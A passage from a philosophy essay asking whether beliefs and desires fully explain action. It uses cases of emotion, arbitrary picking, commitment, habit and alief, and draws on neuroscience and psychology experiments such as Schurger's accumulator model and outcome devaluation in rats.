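Scarantino denies that Regular Matt and Twin Matt differ in how strongly they desire to escape. He says a desire is strong if it wins against competing desires, and the desire to escape wins in both men. But two winning desires can still differ in strength, just as two sprinters can each win a race without being equally fast. The story suggests such a difference, since Twin Matt stops for a child and Regular Matt tramples on one. If Regular Matt saw the child, his desire to escape overcame the kind of concern that made Twin Matt stop.

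Scarantino and Nielsen also object to the idea that emotions involve special desires that are urgent by nature or block out information. A theorist could build any feature of emotional behaviour into such desires, so they would explain nothing. This objection doesn't apply to a Humean who can explain the same behaviour with ordinary desires.

### How fear could work through desire

Yip argues that emotions control the strength of ordinary desires. Fear gives Regular Matt a strong desire to put distance between himself and the tiger. This is different from his desire to be safe, and the two can conflict. If the only exit is behind the tiger, he has to move towards it to reach safety.

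Yip uses this distinction to explain why Regular Matt's behaviour is so inflexible. Sinhababu's formula for motivational force can illustrate the explanation with invented numbers. Suppose both men have a desire to be safe of strength 10. They believe that standing still would raise their chance of safety by 0.8 and that climbing the tree would raise it by 0.1. They are also certain that climbing would take them further from the tiger and that standing still would not. Fear has given Regular Matt a desire for distance of strength 12, while Twin Matt's has a strength of 2.

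| | Standing still | Climbing the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Regular Matt | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | (10 × 0.1) + (12 × 1) = 13 |
| Twin Matt | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | (10 × 0.1) + (2 × 1) = 3 |

Regular Matt climbs even though he believes, like Twin Matt, that standing still is much safer. Calming him down would help, but repeating the advice would not, because he already accepts it.

The same desire can explain why Regular Matt hurries. People take time to decide when their desires are evenly matched or when they are unsure what would satisfy them. He has one dominant desire and an obvious way to satisfy it, so he has little to think about. The desire can also explain why he forgets the exit. If desires direct attention, as Sinhababu holds, his attention will go to where the tiger is and how to get away from it, which leaves little for remembering the door he came through. Yip attributes the trembling to a separate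 effect of fear on the body.

This is a good answer to the tiger case, because it uses only assumptions about desire that Humeans already make. It works less well for Jane, since Yip has to explain why anger would strengthen a desire to attack a photograph. Yip suggests that people learn such desires as they grow up. A girl who gets into trouble for hitting people might take her anger out on objects instead, and after enough repetition, anger might produce a desire to damage things without any reasoning on her part. This explanation could in principle be checked against a real person's childhood, but Jane is fictional, and it would be easy to invent a suitable childhood for almost any act.

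Yip also gives a general argument that emotions must work through beliefs and desires. Suppose a large man steals your money. Anger gives you an urge to punch him, and fear gives you an urge to back away. To see that punching him would put you in more danger, you need to represent the results of each act and compare them. An emotion that moved your fist directly would bypass this comparison. The argument is plausible when someone has conflicting emotions and time to weigh them. It doesn't rule out emotions causing action directly in simpler cases, though some of those, such as jumping back from a looming car, are close to reflexes.

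The psychologist Agnes Moors goes further than Yip. She treats emotional behaviour as goal-directed behaviour in which the goals have a high value, and holds that the concept of emotion adds nothing useful to the explanation. *Moors' Eliminativism Cross-Examined* (2026) argues against her view. On Yip's account, emotions are still real causes, distinct from the desires they affect. This account depends on a difference between strengthening a desire and causing action directly, which in turn depends on what counts as a desire.

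### Doing justice to a situation

Bennett thinks both sides have overlooked a kind of reason. In Homer's *Iliad*, Hector kills Patroclus, whom Achilles loves. Achilles kills Hector and drags the body around the walls of Troy while Hector's father watches. Achilles does not suppose that this will bring Patroclus back.

Kovach and De Lancey hold that certain emotions trigger characteristic patterns of behaviour more or less automatically, through mechanisms that people share with other animals. Bennett replies that Achilles's behaviour is too specific to be explained this way. Achilles sees Patroclus's death as a defeat as well as a loss, and he refuses to accept defeat from Hector, whom he regards as beneath him. He treats Hector as less than human by degrading his body and denying his family a funeral. Patroclus's mother would also have grieved, but she probably would not have done this,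 because she would not have taken the death as a blow to her pride.

Bennett concludes that Achilles acted for an *expressive reason*. Someone who acts for such a reason aims to do justice to a situation, not to change it. For example, a believer falls to their knees in church because lowering themselves seems to fit the greatness of their god. By contrast, someone who comes home and runs from a human shape in a dark corner is acting because of fear but is not expressing it in this sense.

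Bennett is mainly concerned with whether emotional actions can be rational, and expressive reasons are considerations in favour of an action, not mental states that cause it. The proposal may help the Humean. If the believer wants to honour their god and believes that kneeling does so, they have the kind of belief that Hursthouse thought was missing. Hursthouse could answer that this makes the believer too reflective, just as saying that Jane wanted to express her hatred would make Jane too reflective. Bennett leaves open how far the account extends, including whether it covers simple acts such as jumping for joy.

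### Acts without a goal

Wiegman (2020) challenges the belief-desire model more directly, by denying that emotional actions always have a goal. He proposes two conditions for acting because of a goal. The person must choose what to do based on information that it will bring the goal closer, and should normally stop once they see that they have reached it. A man who goes to the kitchen for a beer heads for the fridge because he thinks the beer is there, and he stops looking once he has one.

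Angry people meet the first condition, since they can be inventive about how to hurt someone. Wiegman doubts that they meet the second. Perhaps only an apology from Joan would end Jane's anger, but Jane tears up a photograph, which won't produce one. Afterwards she is as angry as before, and she may go on to something else. What guides her choice of act is different from what would end her behaviour. Wiegman compares this to a thermostat, which keeps a room warm without any conception of what the warmth is for. If he is right, Jane's anger organises her behaviour without giving it a goal, so it is not a desire.

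Experiments on displaced aggression seem to fit this view. In one, the experimenters gave half of the participants difficult anagrams to solve while jarring music played, and repeatedly told them in a frustrated voice to speak up. The other half had easy anagrams, soft music and neutral interruptions. An assistant then gave everyone a second task. For half of each group, she or he misread some of the prompts and politely told the participants that they had done worse than average. Finally, the participants rated the assistant, believing that their ratings would affect the assistant's chances of getting a summer internship. Only those who had been through both the harder first task and the assistant's mistakes gave poor ratings.

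It is hard to say what these participants were trying to achieve. If they had only wanted to punish the assistant for making mistakes, unprovoked participants should have given poor ratings too. If provocation had made people want to harm whoever was nearest, it should have lowered the ratings even when the assistant made no mistakes.

A Humean can say that provocation strengthens a desire to hit back at anyone who gets in one's way. This desire had no target until the assistant made mistakes and delivered bad news. The explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not measure the desire separately. The explanation would be more convincing if provoked participants became less harsh when they believed nobody would read their ratings.

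Yip has two replies to Wiegman. One is that some desires are for an activity rather than a result. Someone who wants to be dancing doesn't stop after the first few steps. Similarly, Jane might want to be destroying things that remind her of Joan, and the man who goes on shooting the dead dog might want to be attacking it. The other is that satisfying a desire need not end the emotion that produced it. If anger makes Jane want to humiliate Joan in front of their colleagues, she may stop trying once she has done it and still resent Joan.

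The second reply weakens Wiegman's argument considerably, because it allows Jane to have a series of ordinary desires while she stays angry. The first reply is easier to misuse. If a Humean can always describe continued behaviour as satisfying a desire for the activity, the requirement that people stop when they reach their goal no longer rules anything out, so the Humean needs evidence in each case that the person wanted the activity itself.

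### Love and hatred that last

A sentiment is a lasting emotional attitude, such as Jane's hatred of Joan. Jane may have hated Joan for ten years, even if her attack on the photograph takes only a minute. She still hates Joan while she is asleep or thinking about something else, so her hatred can't consist in what she is feeling at the time.

We can understand Jane's hatred of Joan as a standing disposition to feel angry when Joan succeeds and pleased when she fails, to want things to go badly for her, and to notice her faults. If that is all her hatred is, it causes her actions only indirectly. When Jane hears that Joan has been promoted, her hatred explains why the news makes her furious and why she wants to spoil the celebration. Her desire to spoil it, together with her beliefs about how to do so, then explains what she does.

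The argument from the two men and the tiger gives no reason to think that sentiments do more than this. It relied on urgency, forgotten information and trembling, and actions done from a lasting sentiment often show none of these. A son who phones his mother every Sunday out of love may be in no hurry, and he may carefully allow for the time difference. Another son might make the same call, also wanting to please his mother, because he hopes to stay in her will. A further desire distinguishes the two sons, and it would become obvious if she lost her money.

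Love may still seem to be more than a collection of dispositions, because it can last while the feelings and desires that go with it change. Parents want to hold their baby, later want their teenager home by midnight, and later still want to avoid interfering in their adult child's life. A Humean can say that what lasts is a desire for the child's life to go well, which leads to different desires as the parents' beliefs about the child change.

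David Velleman argues that love is not a desire of this kind. People can dearly love a relative whose company they can't stand, which also counts against the idea that love always aims at closeness. On his view, love is an awareness of another person's value that makes one emotionally vulnerable to them. That awareness might be a different kind of state from desire, or something closer to an evaluative belief. But it would still seem to influence action only indirectly. Someone who is vulnerable to their aunt in this way is more easily moved by her troubles, and so comes to want to help her.

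Sentiments can also move people long after an episode of emotion has passed. Scarantino mentions Stan, who writes a letter of complaint about his boss the day after the boss insulted him in a meeting. Stan may be calm by then, but he may still want the boss to face consequences, so his calmness doesn't show that resentment caused him to write the letter without the help of a desire.

A sentiment causes an action directly only if neither an episode of emotion nor a desire comes between them. Suppose a father walks past his daughter at breakfast and ruffles her hair while wondering whether he has missed his bus. He notices no surge of affection and has no purpose in mind. His love might have moved him directly, but he might also have felt a faint affection, had a brief desire to touch her, or acted out of habit. He wouldn't have ruffled the hair of a child he didn't love, so his love is one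 of the causes, but it could have had its effect years earlier by giving him the habit.

Once the alternatives are ruled out, it is hard to say what the father's love is. If he felt no warmth, would not have minded if his daughter had ducked, and had never done this before, it is unclear why anyone should call what he did an act of love and not an idle movement of the hand. If love is a disposition to feel, want and notice certain things, nothing that makes up love caused his action. Anyone who thinks that his love moved him directly must say what else it is. Scarantino and Nielsen say that it is a tendency to seek closeness. But Smith would call such a state a desire, since it sets closeness as an end and disposes the father to bring it about.

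## Choices made when nothing favours either option

An emotion can explain an action that expresses it, but for some other actions, nothing seems to explain why the person did one thing and not another. A shopper wants tomato soup and finds two identical tins side by side. She has no reason to prefer either, yet she takes the left one.

"Picking and Choosing" (1977), by Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, distinguishes two ways of selecting an option. People choose when they decide on the basis of reasons, and they pick when they are strictly indifferent between the options. Ullmann-Margalit thinks that picking is very common, especially in commercial societies, where life would be much harder if people tried to choose every time. But even a slight preference rules out strict indifference. If a shopper is deciding between two tins of the same soup, and the left one is nearer and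 she would rather not stretch, she has a reason to take it, so she is choosing.

### Why a tin, and why the left one

The belief-desire model explains why the shopper takes a tin. It also explains why taking the left one is intentional, since she wants soup and believes that taking the left tin will get her some. But she has an equally good belief-desire pair for the right tin, so neither pair explains why she takes the left tin *rather than* the right.

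Sinhababu's rule that people do whatever they are most motivated to do doesn't determine which tin the shopper takes. If her desire for soup has a strength of 5 and she is certain that either tin would satisfy it, her motivation to take each tin has a force of 5, so neither is stronger. Shoppers still pick a tin, unlike the donkey in the old story of Buridan's ass, which starves midway between two equal piles of hay because it is no more motivated to go to one than to the other.

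Suppose a shopper wants soup and takes the left of two identical tins. One might argue that a further mental state, perhaps an act of will, must break the tie. She takes the left tin intentionally, and she controls her hand as it moves, since she would switch to the right tin if someone called out that the left one was leaking. So something in her mind is directing her hand to the left, but her desire for soup doesn't favour that tin.

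However, this control might begin only after the tie is broken. Random activity in her nervous system could break the tie in favour of the left tin, and she would then intend to take it. The intention would guide her hand, but it wouldn't follow that a mental state had broken the tie. If random activity did so, the completeness claim would still stand, because it covers only mental causes, but the stronger claim that a person's beliefs and desires always determine which of two things they do would be false.

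### Three ways chance could enter

Chance could first affect the strength of the desires themselves. Sinhababu explains Tanya's wavering between vodka and tequila this way. When two belief-desire pairs are about equally strong, slight fluctuations, perhaps set off by something in the surroundings, can make one stronger. If Tanya orders vodka, she does so because she wanted it slightly more than tequila at that moment. A desire still causes her order, even though chance affected how strong that desire was.

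This works better for Tanya than for the shopper. Tanya has two desires, one for each drink, which can rise and fall separately. The shopper has a single desire for soup, and if it grows stronger, it still favours both tins equally. Sinhababu could appeal to the effect of vivid images. If the shopper happens to look at the left tin, seeing it might strengthen her motivation to take it, so chance would affect her choice through where she looked.

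Alternatively, chance could affect the step from desire to action, while the desires stay the same. Psychologists and economists often describe this with the logistic choice rule, which text-generating programs also use to select words. The probability of each option is proportional to exp(value/*T*), where *T* sets how much chance matters. For two options, A and B:

probability of A = exp(value of A / *T*) ÷ [exp(value of A / *T*) + exp(value of B / *T*)]

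If vodka has a value of 2 for Tanya and tequila a value of 1, the probability that she chooses vodka at *T* = 1 is 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. At *T* = 0.1, it rises to 99.995%. If the two values are equal, as with the soup tins, each option has a probability of 50% whatever *T* is.

If the noise enters at this step, Tanya orders tequila about a quarter of the time at *T* = 1 even though she wants vodka more. That would contradict Sinhababu's claim that people do what they are most motivated to do, but not the completeness claim.

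We can't tell from Tanya's orders alone where the noise enters. If her desires fluctuate according to a Gumbel distribution and she always orders the drink she wants more at the time, she will again order vodka 73% of the time. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need other signs of desire. If her desires fluctuate, her thoughts and her expectations about what she will drink should change with them. If only the last step is noisy, she might look forward to vodka all the way to the bar and be surprised when she orders tequila.

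The third possibility is that the person lets chance decide. The shopper could let heads mean the left tin and then toss a coin. If it lands heads, she believes that it did and wants to do what the coin indicates, so a belief-desire pair explains why she takes the left tin rather than the right. The coin's landing affects her action by causing that belief, like any other event she learns about. But she had no reason to assign heads to the left tin, so she had already made one arbitrary pick before the toss. Tossing a coin can therefore move the problem to an earlier choice without removing it.

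### Noise and the moment of action

Neuroscientists have looked for this kind of noise mostly by studying when people move rather than which option they choose. A slow build-up of electrical activity over the brain's motor areas, called the readiness potential, begins a second or more before a spontaneous movement. Benjamin Libet found in the 1980s that it starts before the time at which people say they felt an urge to move. Many took this to mean that the brain decides before the person is aware of deciding.

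Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed a different explanation. They asked 16 people to watch a dot circle a clock face every three seconds. After the first circuit, participants could press a button whenever they liked, without planning the moment in advance. In the researchers' model, three things affect the level of activity in the motor system:

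- a constant push, which reflects the fact that participants are supposed to press at some point;
- a leak, which drains activity away faster the more there is;
- random noise.

The person moves when the activity reaches a threshold. The model best fitted how long people waited with a push of 0.11, a leak rate of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.298. Without noise, the activity would settle where the push and the leak balance, at 0.11 ÷ 0.5 = 0.22. That is about three-quarters of the threshold, so the person would never move unless noise raised the activity the rest of the way. Without the push, the activity would hover around zero and reach the threshold much less often.

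The push and the noise correspond roughly to the two questions about the soup. Participants press at all because they want to do as they were asked and believe the task requires pressing the button. The noise explains why they press at one moment and not half a second later. *The performance of mind* makes a similar point about Libet's experiment: the participants had already formed a conscious intention to move, and only the exact timing was still open.

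The model also explains why the readiness potential looks like preparation. Researchers line up their recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity that came before it. The averages therefore include only the stretches in which noise happened to carry the activity up to the threshold, and leave out similar rises that fell back. With the settings that fitted the waiting times, the model also closely reproduced the shape of the build-up.

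Schurger and colleagues then tested a new prediction. In further trials, participants had to press as soon as they heard a click, which came at an unpredictable time. If the activity is always fluctuating, some clicks should come when it is already near the threshold, and people should respond faster to those. In the 13 people with usable recordings, the fastest third of responses followed a stronger build-up than the slowest third. This difference was present in the half-second before the click, when participants could hardly have been preparing for it because they couldn't predict when it would come.

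Schurger and colleagues acknowledged that this shows only that the readiness potential *could* reflect spontaneous fluctuations. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, object that the evidence for a role of random fluctuations is still indirect. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, by Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), participants waiting for a target either could skip ahead when they liked or were told when to skip. Brain activity became more similar across trials before people skipped by choice, which suggests a consistent process of preparation. The noise model can reproduce this, but only with an added assumption.

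The timing in the 2012 experiment wasn't wholly random either. People pressed slightly more often when the dot was near the bottom of the clock, and a long wait tended to follow another long wait. Schurger and colleagues suspect that automatic tendencies caused these patterns, but they can't rule out strategy. If some participants were trying to make their timing look random, their beliefs and desires affected when they pressed as well as whether they did.

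### Noise and the option taken

Schurger and colleagues suggest that the same noise could decide between options, so someone who is somewhat hungry and somewhat thirsty might reach for a muffin or a cup of coffee depending on a fluctuation. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, studied a choice more like the one between soup tins. Participants rated 50 charities and then saw them in pairs. In some blocks, they pressed a key to choose which charity might receive $1,000. In others, both charities might receive $500 whichever key they pressed. The researchers analysed data from 18 of the 20 participants.

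| | Choice affected the donation | Choice made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Presses that matched earlier ratings | 91% | 52% |
| Average time to respond | 2.3 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| Readiness potential | Absent or much weaker | Clear |

When the choice made no difference, people's presses matched their preferences close to 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Preference may still have had a slight influence, since the match was 54% for pairs with very different ratings and 49% for pairs with similar ones.

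Maoz and colleagues conclude that noise drives arbitrary decisions, while the value of the options drives those that matter. Their model, which has separate components for noise and value, reproduced the pattern in the recordings. This match supports their conclusion less than it seems to. For the decisions that mattered, they gave the noise component no threshold, so it could not trigger a movement. The model's lack of a clear build-up before those decisions follows largely from that assumption.

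Later experiments have not consistently found the same difference in brain activity. *A multi-measurement study of the relation between deliberation and volition* (2025), by Pech, Caspar and colleagues including Maoz, found the opposite. Fifty people squeezed a handgrip to select one of two options, sometimes for money and sometimes for nothing. The readiness potential was stronger before the rewarded choices. The evidence was modest, as the data were only two to four times more likely if there was a difference than if there was none. The task also differed from the earlier one, because participants had to wait at least a second before responding and earned money for themselves rather than for a charity.

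Pech and colleagues also list three earlier experiments that found no significant difference, though they note that the statistical methods in those studies couldn't show that there was none. In one of the experiments, people decided to make either a 192-metre bungee jump or a one-metre jump. Still, the results across studies are mixed, so the readiness potential is not a reliable sign that noise settled a choice.

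Arbitrary and meaningful decisions may not need separate mechanisms. In Fong, Garrett and colleagues (2026), *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes*, 49 people either chose between the two colours of a balloon or accepted the only colour on offer. In both cases, two of the recorded brain signals built up to a fixed level before the response, and rose faster when people responded faster. Fong and colleagues describe a theory in which a single process adds up preferences when a person has them and mostly noise when they don't. Their results fit that theory, but the experiment didn't test the part about noise because participants could choose the colours they liked.

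The behaviour of the charity participants is better evidence about picking than their readiness potentials. It shows that lasting preferences between the charities hardly affected which key they pressed, but it doesn't rule out an effect of other mental states. Someone might have felt a brief urge to press the left key, or followed a rule of alternating between keys. Beliefs and desires would account for both cases, because an urge is a desire, and someone following the rule wants to follow it and believes that the left key is next.

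It is also unclear whether the fluctuating activity is a mental state. *Probing for intentions* reports that the build-up was unrelated to whether people said they were aware of preparing to move, and concludes that it doesn't mark the start of a conscious intention. The build-up could still be an unconscious desire to press. But the activity in Schurger's model rises and falls even when nothing makes pressing now more attractive than pressing later, and calling each rise a desire would add nothing to the explanation.

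The review *From Freedom From to Freedom To* raises the question of what a decision to "move now" could cause if the threshold is crossed at a random time. One answer is that crossing the threshold is how the person forms an intention to move. Noise would then cause the intention, and the intention would cause the movement. A mental state with a random origin can still have effects. For example, a belief formed by watching a coin land can guide what someone does.

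### Committing to one of two options

Some choices that reasons fail to settle may stay unsettled even when one option improves slightly. Suppose a graduate must choose between a career in law and a career in music, and neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, a small advantage would settle the matter, as a penny off one tin would for the shopper. But an extra £500 a year for the lawyer might leave the graduate as torn as before. The philosopher Ruth Chang concludes that such options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Critics reply that one career may be better without the graduate knowing it, or that "better" is too vague for the question to have an answer.

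The disagreement bears on what makes a choice hard. Ullmann-Margalit (2007), in *Difficult Choices*, argues that in rational choice theory no choice is difficult in principle. If the aim is to maximise some value, only the calculation can be difficult. If Chang is right, the graduate could finish every calculation and still have a decision to make.

Chang thinks that the graduate can commit herself to music instead of tossing a coin, and so give herself a reason to pursue it that she didn't have before. In "Commitments, Reasons, and the Will" (2013), Chang applies a similar idea to love, arguing that committing to a partner itself gives someone special reasons to care for the partner's interests.

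This is mainly a claim about where reasons come from, and it could be true without adding a new cause of action. Once she has committed herself, the graduate may want to become a good musician and believe that she has a special reason to practise. If that desire and belief get her to the piano each morning, her commitment is an earlier cause that works through them.

If the commitment moves her directly, it looks very much like an intention. She treats the question as closed, stops reading about law schools and plans around her music. The commitment has wider effects than an intention to accept a place at a particular conservatoire, because she would apply elsewhere if the conservatoire withdrew its offer, and she would give music extra weight when deciding where to live. But Bratman's policies of treating something as a source of reasons are intentions too, and they would have the same effects.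 So if intentions are a third kind of cause, alongside beliefs and desires, a commitment would be one of them, and there is little reason to count it as a fourth kind.

The graduate's choice to commit to music rather than law also needs explaining. If she already wanted a musical life more, that desire explains it. If nothing favoured music, she might just as easily have committed to law, and her commitment resembles a pick that she then stuck to. Chang would object that committing is something the graduate does, whereas noise merely happens to her. Even if that is so, it doesn't explain why she committed to music. Ullmann-Margalit is more willing to accept that such choices have no further reason, and suggests that picking may underlie, "at the core of our being, what we are". If she is right, a fluctuation like the one that sent the shopper's hand to the left could also have settled the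 graduate's career, even if beliefs and desires explain all the time she later spends at the piano.

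## Habits, skills and automatic reactions

People sometimes do things out of habit that they never meant to do. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) describe a professor, perhaps thinking about research, who tries to enter his building through a door he has used for years, although he knows that it has just closed for renovations. He wants to get to his office, but he doesn't believe that this door will get him there. The belief-desire model has trouble explaining this if trying the door is an intentional action, but the model was never meant to explain what his body does only out of routine.

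### Actions without reasons

Peter Carruthers thinks that philosophers consider too narrow a range of actions. In *Illusions of Intentionality* (2025), he accepts that people choose intentional actions in the light of their beliefs and desires, but argues that much human action is not intentional in this sense, including habits, fast skilled responses and some reactions that emotions cause directly. In *Habits, Skills, and Know-How* (2025), he adds many acts of speech to the list.

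Carruthers's example of a habit is making coffee first thing in the morning. Someone stumbles into the kitchen, reaches for the pot and the grinder, and gets the beans from the cupboard. They once did these things to make coffee, but now the kitchen sets off the sequence. According to Carruthers, they have no goal of making coffee, even an unconscious one. If asked, they will say they wanted coffee and had to grind the beans first. Carruthers thinks this is false, and that people give such explanations because they automatically interpret their own behaviour, just as they interpret other people's. They notice a habit only when it goes wrong. For example, someone goes to the bathroom for nail scissors on a gloomy afternoon, switches on the light, and finds that they are brushing their teeth.

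The toothbrushing example shows that a habit can run without the desire that usually goes with it. It doesn't show that the person making coffee has no desire for coffee, since most people who make it in the morning want some. To find out whether the desire helps cause the action, one would have to remove it and see whether the person still reached for the grinder.

Carruthers's claim that a tennis player starts a return before consciously seeing the ball's path depends on timing. A professional man's first serve in tennis often travels at more than 125 miles per hour, or about 183 feet per second. The court is 78 feet long, and the receiver might stand 12 feet behind the baseline, so the ball has 90 feet to travel:

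90 ÷ 183 = 0.49 seconds

Something a person sees takes almost half a second to reach consciousness. In the same half-second, a player receiving a serve has to choose a forehand or a backhand, follow the ball and swing the racket. Carruthers says that a separate and faster visual system guides most of the stroke.

That system could supply the unconscious belief the Humean needs. Its representation of where the ball is changes as the ball moves, which is enough for a belief on a broad definition. It might not be enough on a narrower one, such as Archer's, which requires that beliefs can serve as premises in reasoning. Before the server hit the ball, the receiver also already wanted to return it. If a coach had told her to send every return down the line, she would presumably have tried to, just as quickly. A background desire can therefore shape a fast response even when there is no time to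 think about it. The desire doesn't explain the exact angle of her wrist, but the Humean doesn't need it to, because she returned the serve on purpose but probably didn't choose that angle.

Carruthers's example of an action caused by emotion is a hiker who turns and runs when a bear comes out from behind a bush. He holds that the hiker first assesses the danger unconsciously. This assessment arouses the body, makes the bear seem bad, and produces an urge to retreat, which the hiker will act on unless something inhibits it. The hiker might say afterwards, "I really wanted to get away." Carruthers denies that the hiker had this desire, because the urge was automatic and the hiker was not pursuing a goal.

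A Humean can reply that an urge to retreat *is* a desire to get away. One test is what the hiker would do if a second bear appeared ahead. If the hiker swerved, the urge would seem to have a goal, which is distance from bears. If the hiker ran on toward the second bear, the urge would look more like a reflex. Even a hiker who swerved might have had no belief about what running would achieve. That would count against the necessity claim but not the completeness claim, as with a bare urge to kick a door.

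Some philosophers say that people are passive when they act from habit, skill or emotion, so these actions are not fully their own. Carruthers concedes that reflection draws on more of a person's beliefs and values, and that it makes sense to hold people especially responsible for what they do after thinking it over. But he replies that people also start many actions spontaneously, and that nobody doubts they are the agents of those actions.

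This is a fair reply, but spontaneous actions can still have a purpose. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, describes someone who runs when they see the last bus about to leave. They might be trying to reach the bus before it goes, or hoping that the driver will see them and wait. They may not know which, because all they felt was dismay at the thought of missing it. Butterfill counts the run as purposive, unlike a response triggered by an association. If that's right, evidence that someone acted before they were conscious of any reason doesn't show that they had no purpose.

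### The glass walkway

The Grand Canyon Skywalk is a glass-floored platform extending 70 feet beyond the rim, about 4,000 feet above the canyon bottom. A reporter visiting in 2007 saw a woman gripping the glass side with one hand and a guard's arm with the other, too frightened to move towards the transparent middle. Visitors like her tremble and hang back, though Gendler (2007) argues in *Alief and Belief* that they are sure the walkway will hold, since otherwise they would never have stepped onto it.

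Gendler calls the state that makes them do so an "alief". Its content on the Skywalk is roughly "Not a safe place to be! Get off!" A typical alief links a representation (the sight of a cliff), a feeling (fear) and preparation for a movement (retreat). Something in the person's surroundings or thoughts triggers all three together, because the person's own or their ancestors' past experience has associated them. A belief needs a desire before it can lead to action, whereas an alief prepares the movement without one. If Gendler is right, and if aliefs cause some intentional actions, the completeness claim is false.

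The visitors could hesitate even if they had no doubt about the glass. Gendler imagines having to cross a glass bridge to save her child. She would be completely certain that it would hold, and she would cross it, but she thinks she would still hesitate and shudder. The visitors also haven't forgotten that the walkway is safe. If they had, they would do something much more dramatic than hang back.

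Imagination doesn't explain all the cases either. In an experiment by Paul Rozin and colleagues, people watched an experimenter pour sugar from the same container into two bottles, then chose which to label "sucrose, table sugar" and which to label "not sodium cyanide, not poison". Many were reluctant to drink Kool-Aid sweetened from the bottle whose label mentioned cyanide. They didn't believe that the bottle contained poison, and the label prompted them to imagine that it didn't. Gendler concludes that the word "cyanide" was enough to activate an alief, regardless of the rest of the label.

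In *Gendler on alief*, Jennifer Nagel (2011) asks what is gained by bundling the three parts of an alief. On the Skywalk, they seem to work in sequence: the sight of the drop makes the visitor anxious, and the anxiety makes her hold back. If so, the best explanation might describe how the parts affect one another and leave out the bundle. Gendler replies that needing three terms to describe an alief doesn't show that it is made of three states. She suggests that belief and desire may have developed out of such clusters, as when a baby associates its mother with warmth and with pursing its lips to drink. Even if this is true of babies, it doesn't show that an adult on the Skywalk is in a single undivided state.

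Nagel also doubts that aliefs can explain behavior without desire. A hungry animal and a full one may see the same hidden food and behave differently. Gendler could say that hunger gives the first animal a different alief, but then she needs a great many aliefs. If she says instead that desire strengthens or weakens the effect of an alief, she gives up part of the reason for thinking that aliefs work separately. Nagel also cites research in which people with spider phobia had no stronger automatic negative associations with spiders than other people did. Unlike those with the phobia, the other people seemed able to override these associations, so an association alone doesn't explain why someone flees.

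Perhaps, then, visitors to the Skywalk have a very inflexible desire for self-preservation, which responds even to the appearance of danger. Yip's account of fear makes this suggestion more exact by separating a desire for distance from a desire to be safe. The sight of the drop might give the woman a strong desire to be away from it. She can believe that the middle of the walkway is perfectly safe and still not want to go there, because it would take her further out over the canyon. Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, likewise argues that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of Gendler's cases. Other critics would explain each case separately, using whatever mixture of belief, desire, imagination and perception fits best.

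Eric Mandelbaum puts the objection as a dilemma. If aliefs have contents that can be true or false, it is unclear how they differ from states that psychologists already recognise. If they are merely strings of associations, they can't explain what Gendler wants them to explain.

These objections are strong against the Skywalk, but weaker against an example from Gendler's own life. She had left her wallet at home before a flight and borrowed cash from a friend. While she was thanking him and explaining that she didn't have her wallet, she was searching her bag for it to put the cash in. She wanted to put the money somewhere safe, but a belief-desire explanation also requires her to have believed that the wallet was in the bag, which is the opposite of what she was saying. A Humean could claim that she also unconsciously believed it was there, but the only sign of this belief is the search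 it is supposed to explain.

However, a habit of reaching for a wallet when holding cash would be enough to explain the wallet case, without a bundle of representation, feeling and movement. Much of what remains of Gendler's argument for alief is therefore an argument for habit.

### Taking the desire away

The standard test for habits is outcome devaluation, which the psychologists Adams and Dickinson developed with rats. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe the usual procedure:

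1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the researchers make the food unwanted. They either let the rat eat its fill or pair the food with a drug that causes nausea.
3. The rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.
4. The researchers see whether it presses less than it would for food it still wants.

The lever has to stop delivering food during the test, because otherwise the rat might learn by trial and error that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. Without pellets, it can press less only by combining what it already learned about the lever with its new attitude to the food. A creature that acts on beliefs and desires should be able to do this.

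Rats press less for the unwanted food after moderate training, but they keep pressing after extensive training. Researchers conclude that by then the lever and its surroundings trigger the pressing directly.

An unconscious belief doesn't help the Humean, because the rat may well still believe that pressing brings food, but it no longer wants the food. That also makes it hard to appeal to a background desire. The Humean could say that after so much practice the rat wants to press the lever for its own sake. But unless there is some other sign of this desire, such as the rat running through a maze to reach the lever or continuing to work at it when it is jammed, "desire" is just another name for the habit. The Humean's most promising reply is that the overtrained rat is not acting intentionally.

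Long training can separate behaviour from desire, but it often doesn't. The review *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* reports that many experiments found no habits even after extensive practice, including one in which rats learned two actions for two different foods. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats with at least 100 training sessions still pressed less for alcohol when they had just had some.

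### Stale popcorn

In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) looked for the same effect in existing habits. They gave 98 people at a campus cinema a box of popcorn each, either an hour or a week old, and showed them 15 minutes of film trailers. Another 60 people watched music videos in a meeting room, where they were not used to eating popcorn. Afterwards everyone rated the popcorn and said how often they ate it at the cinema.

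People liked the stale popcorn less whether or not they had a popcorn habit. In the cinema, stale popcorn scored an average of 2.60 out of 7, and fresh popcorn 3.51. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less of the box people ate when the popcorn was stale.

| Habit of eating popcorn at the cinema | In the cinema | In the meeting room |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30 | 11 |
| Moderate | 20 | 17 |
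| Strong | 10 | 23 |

In the cinema, the difference between how much fresh and stale popcorn people with strong habits ate was not statistically significant, and Neal and colleagues conclude that these people ate about 63% of the box either way. In a second experiment, all the participants were in a cinema, but some had to eat with the hand they didn't normally use. People with strong habits again ate as much stale popcorn as fresh when they used their usual hand, but ate less of the stale when they used the other.

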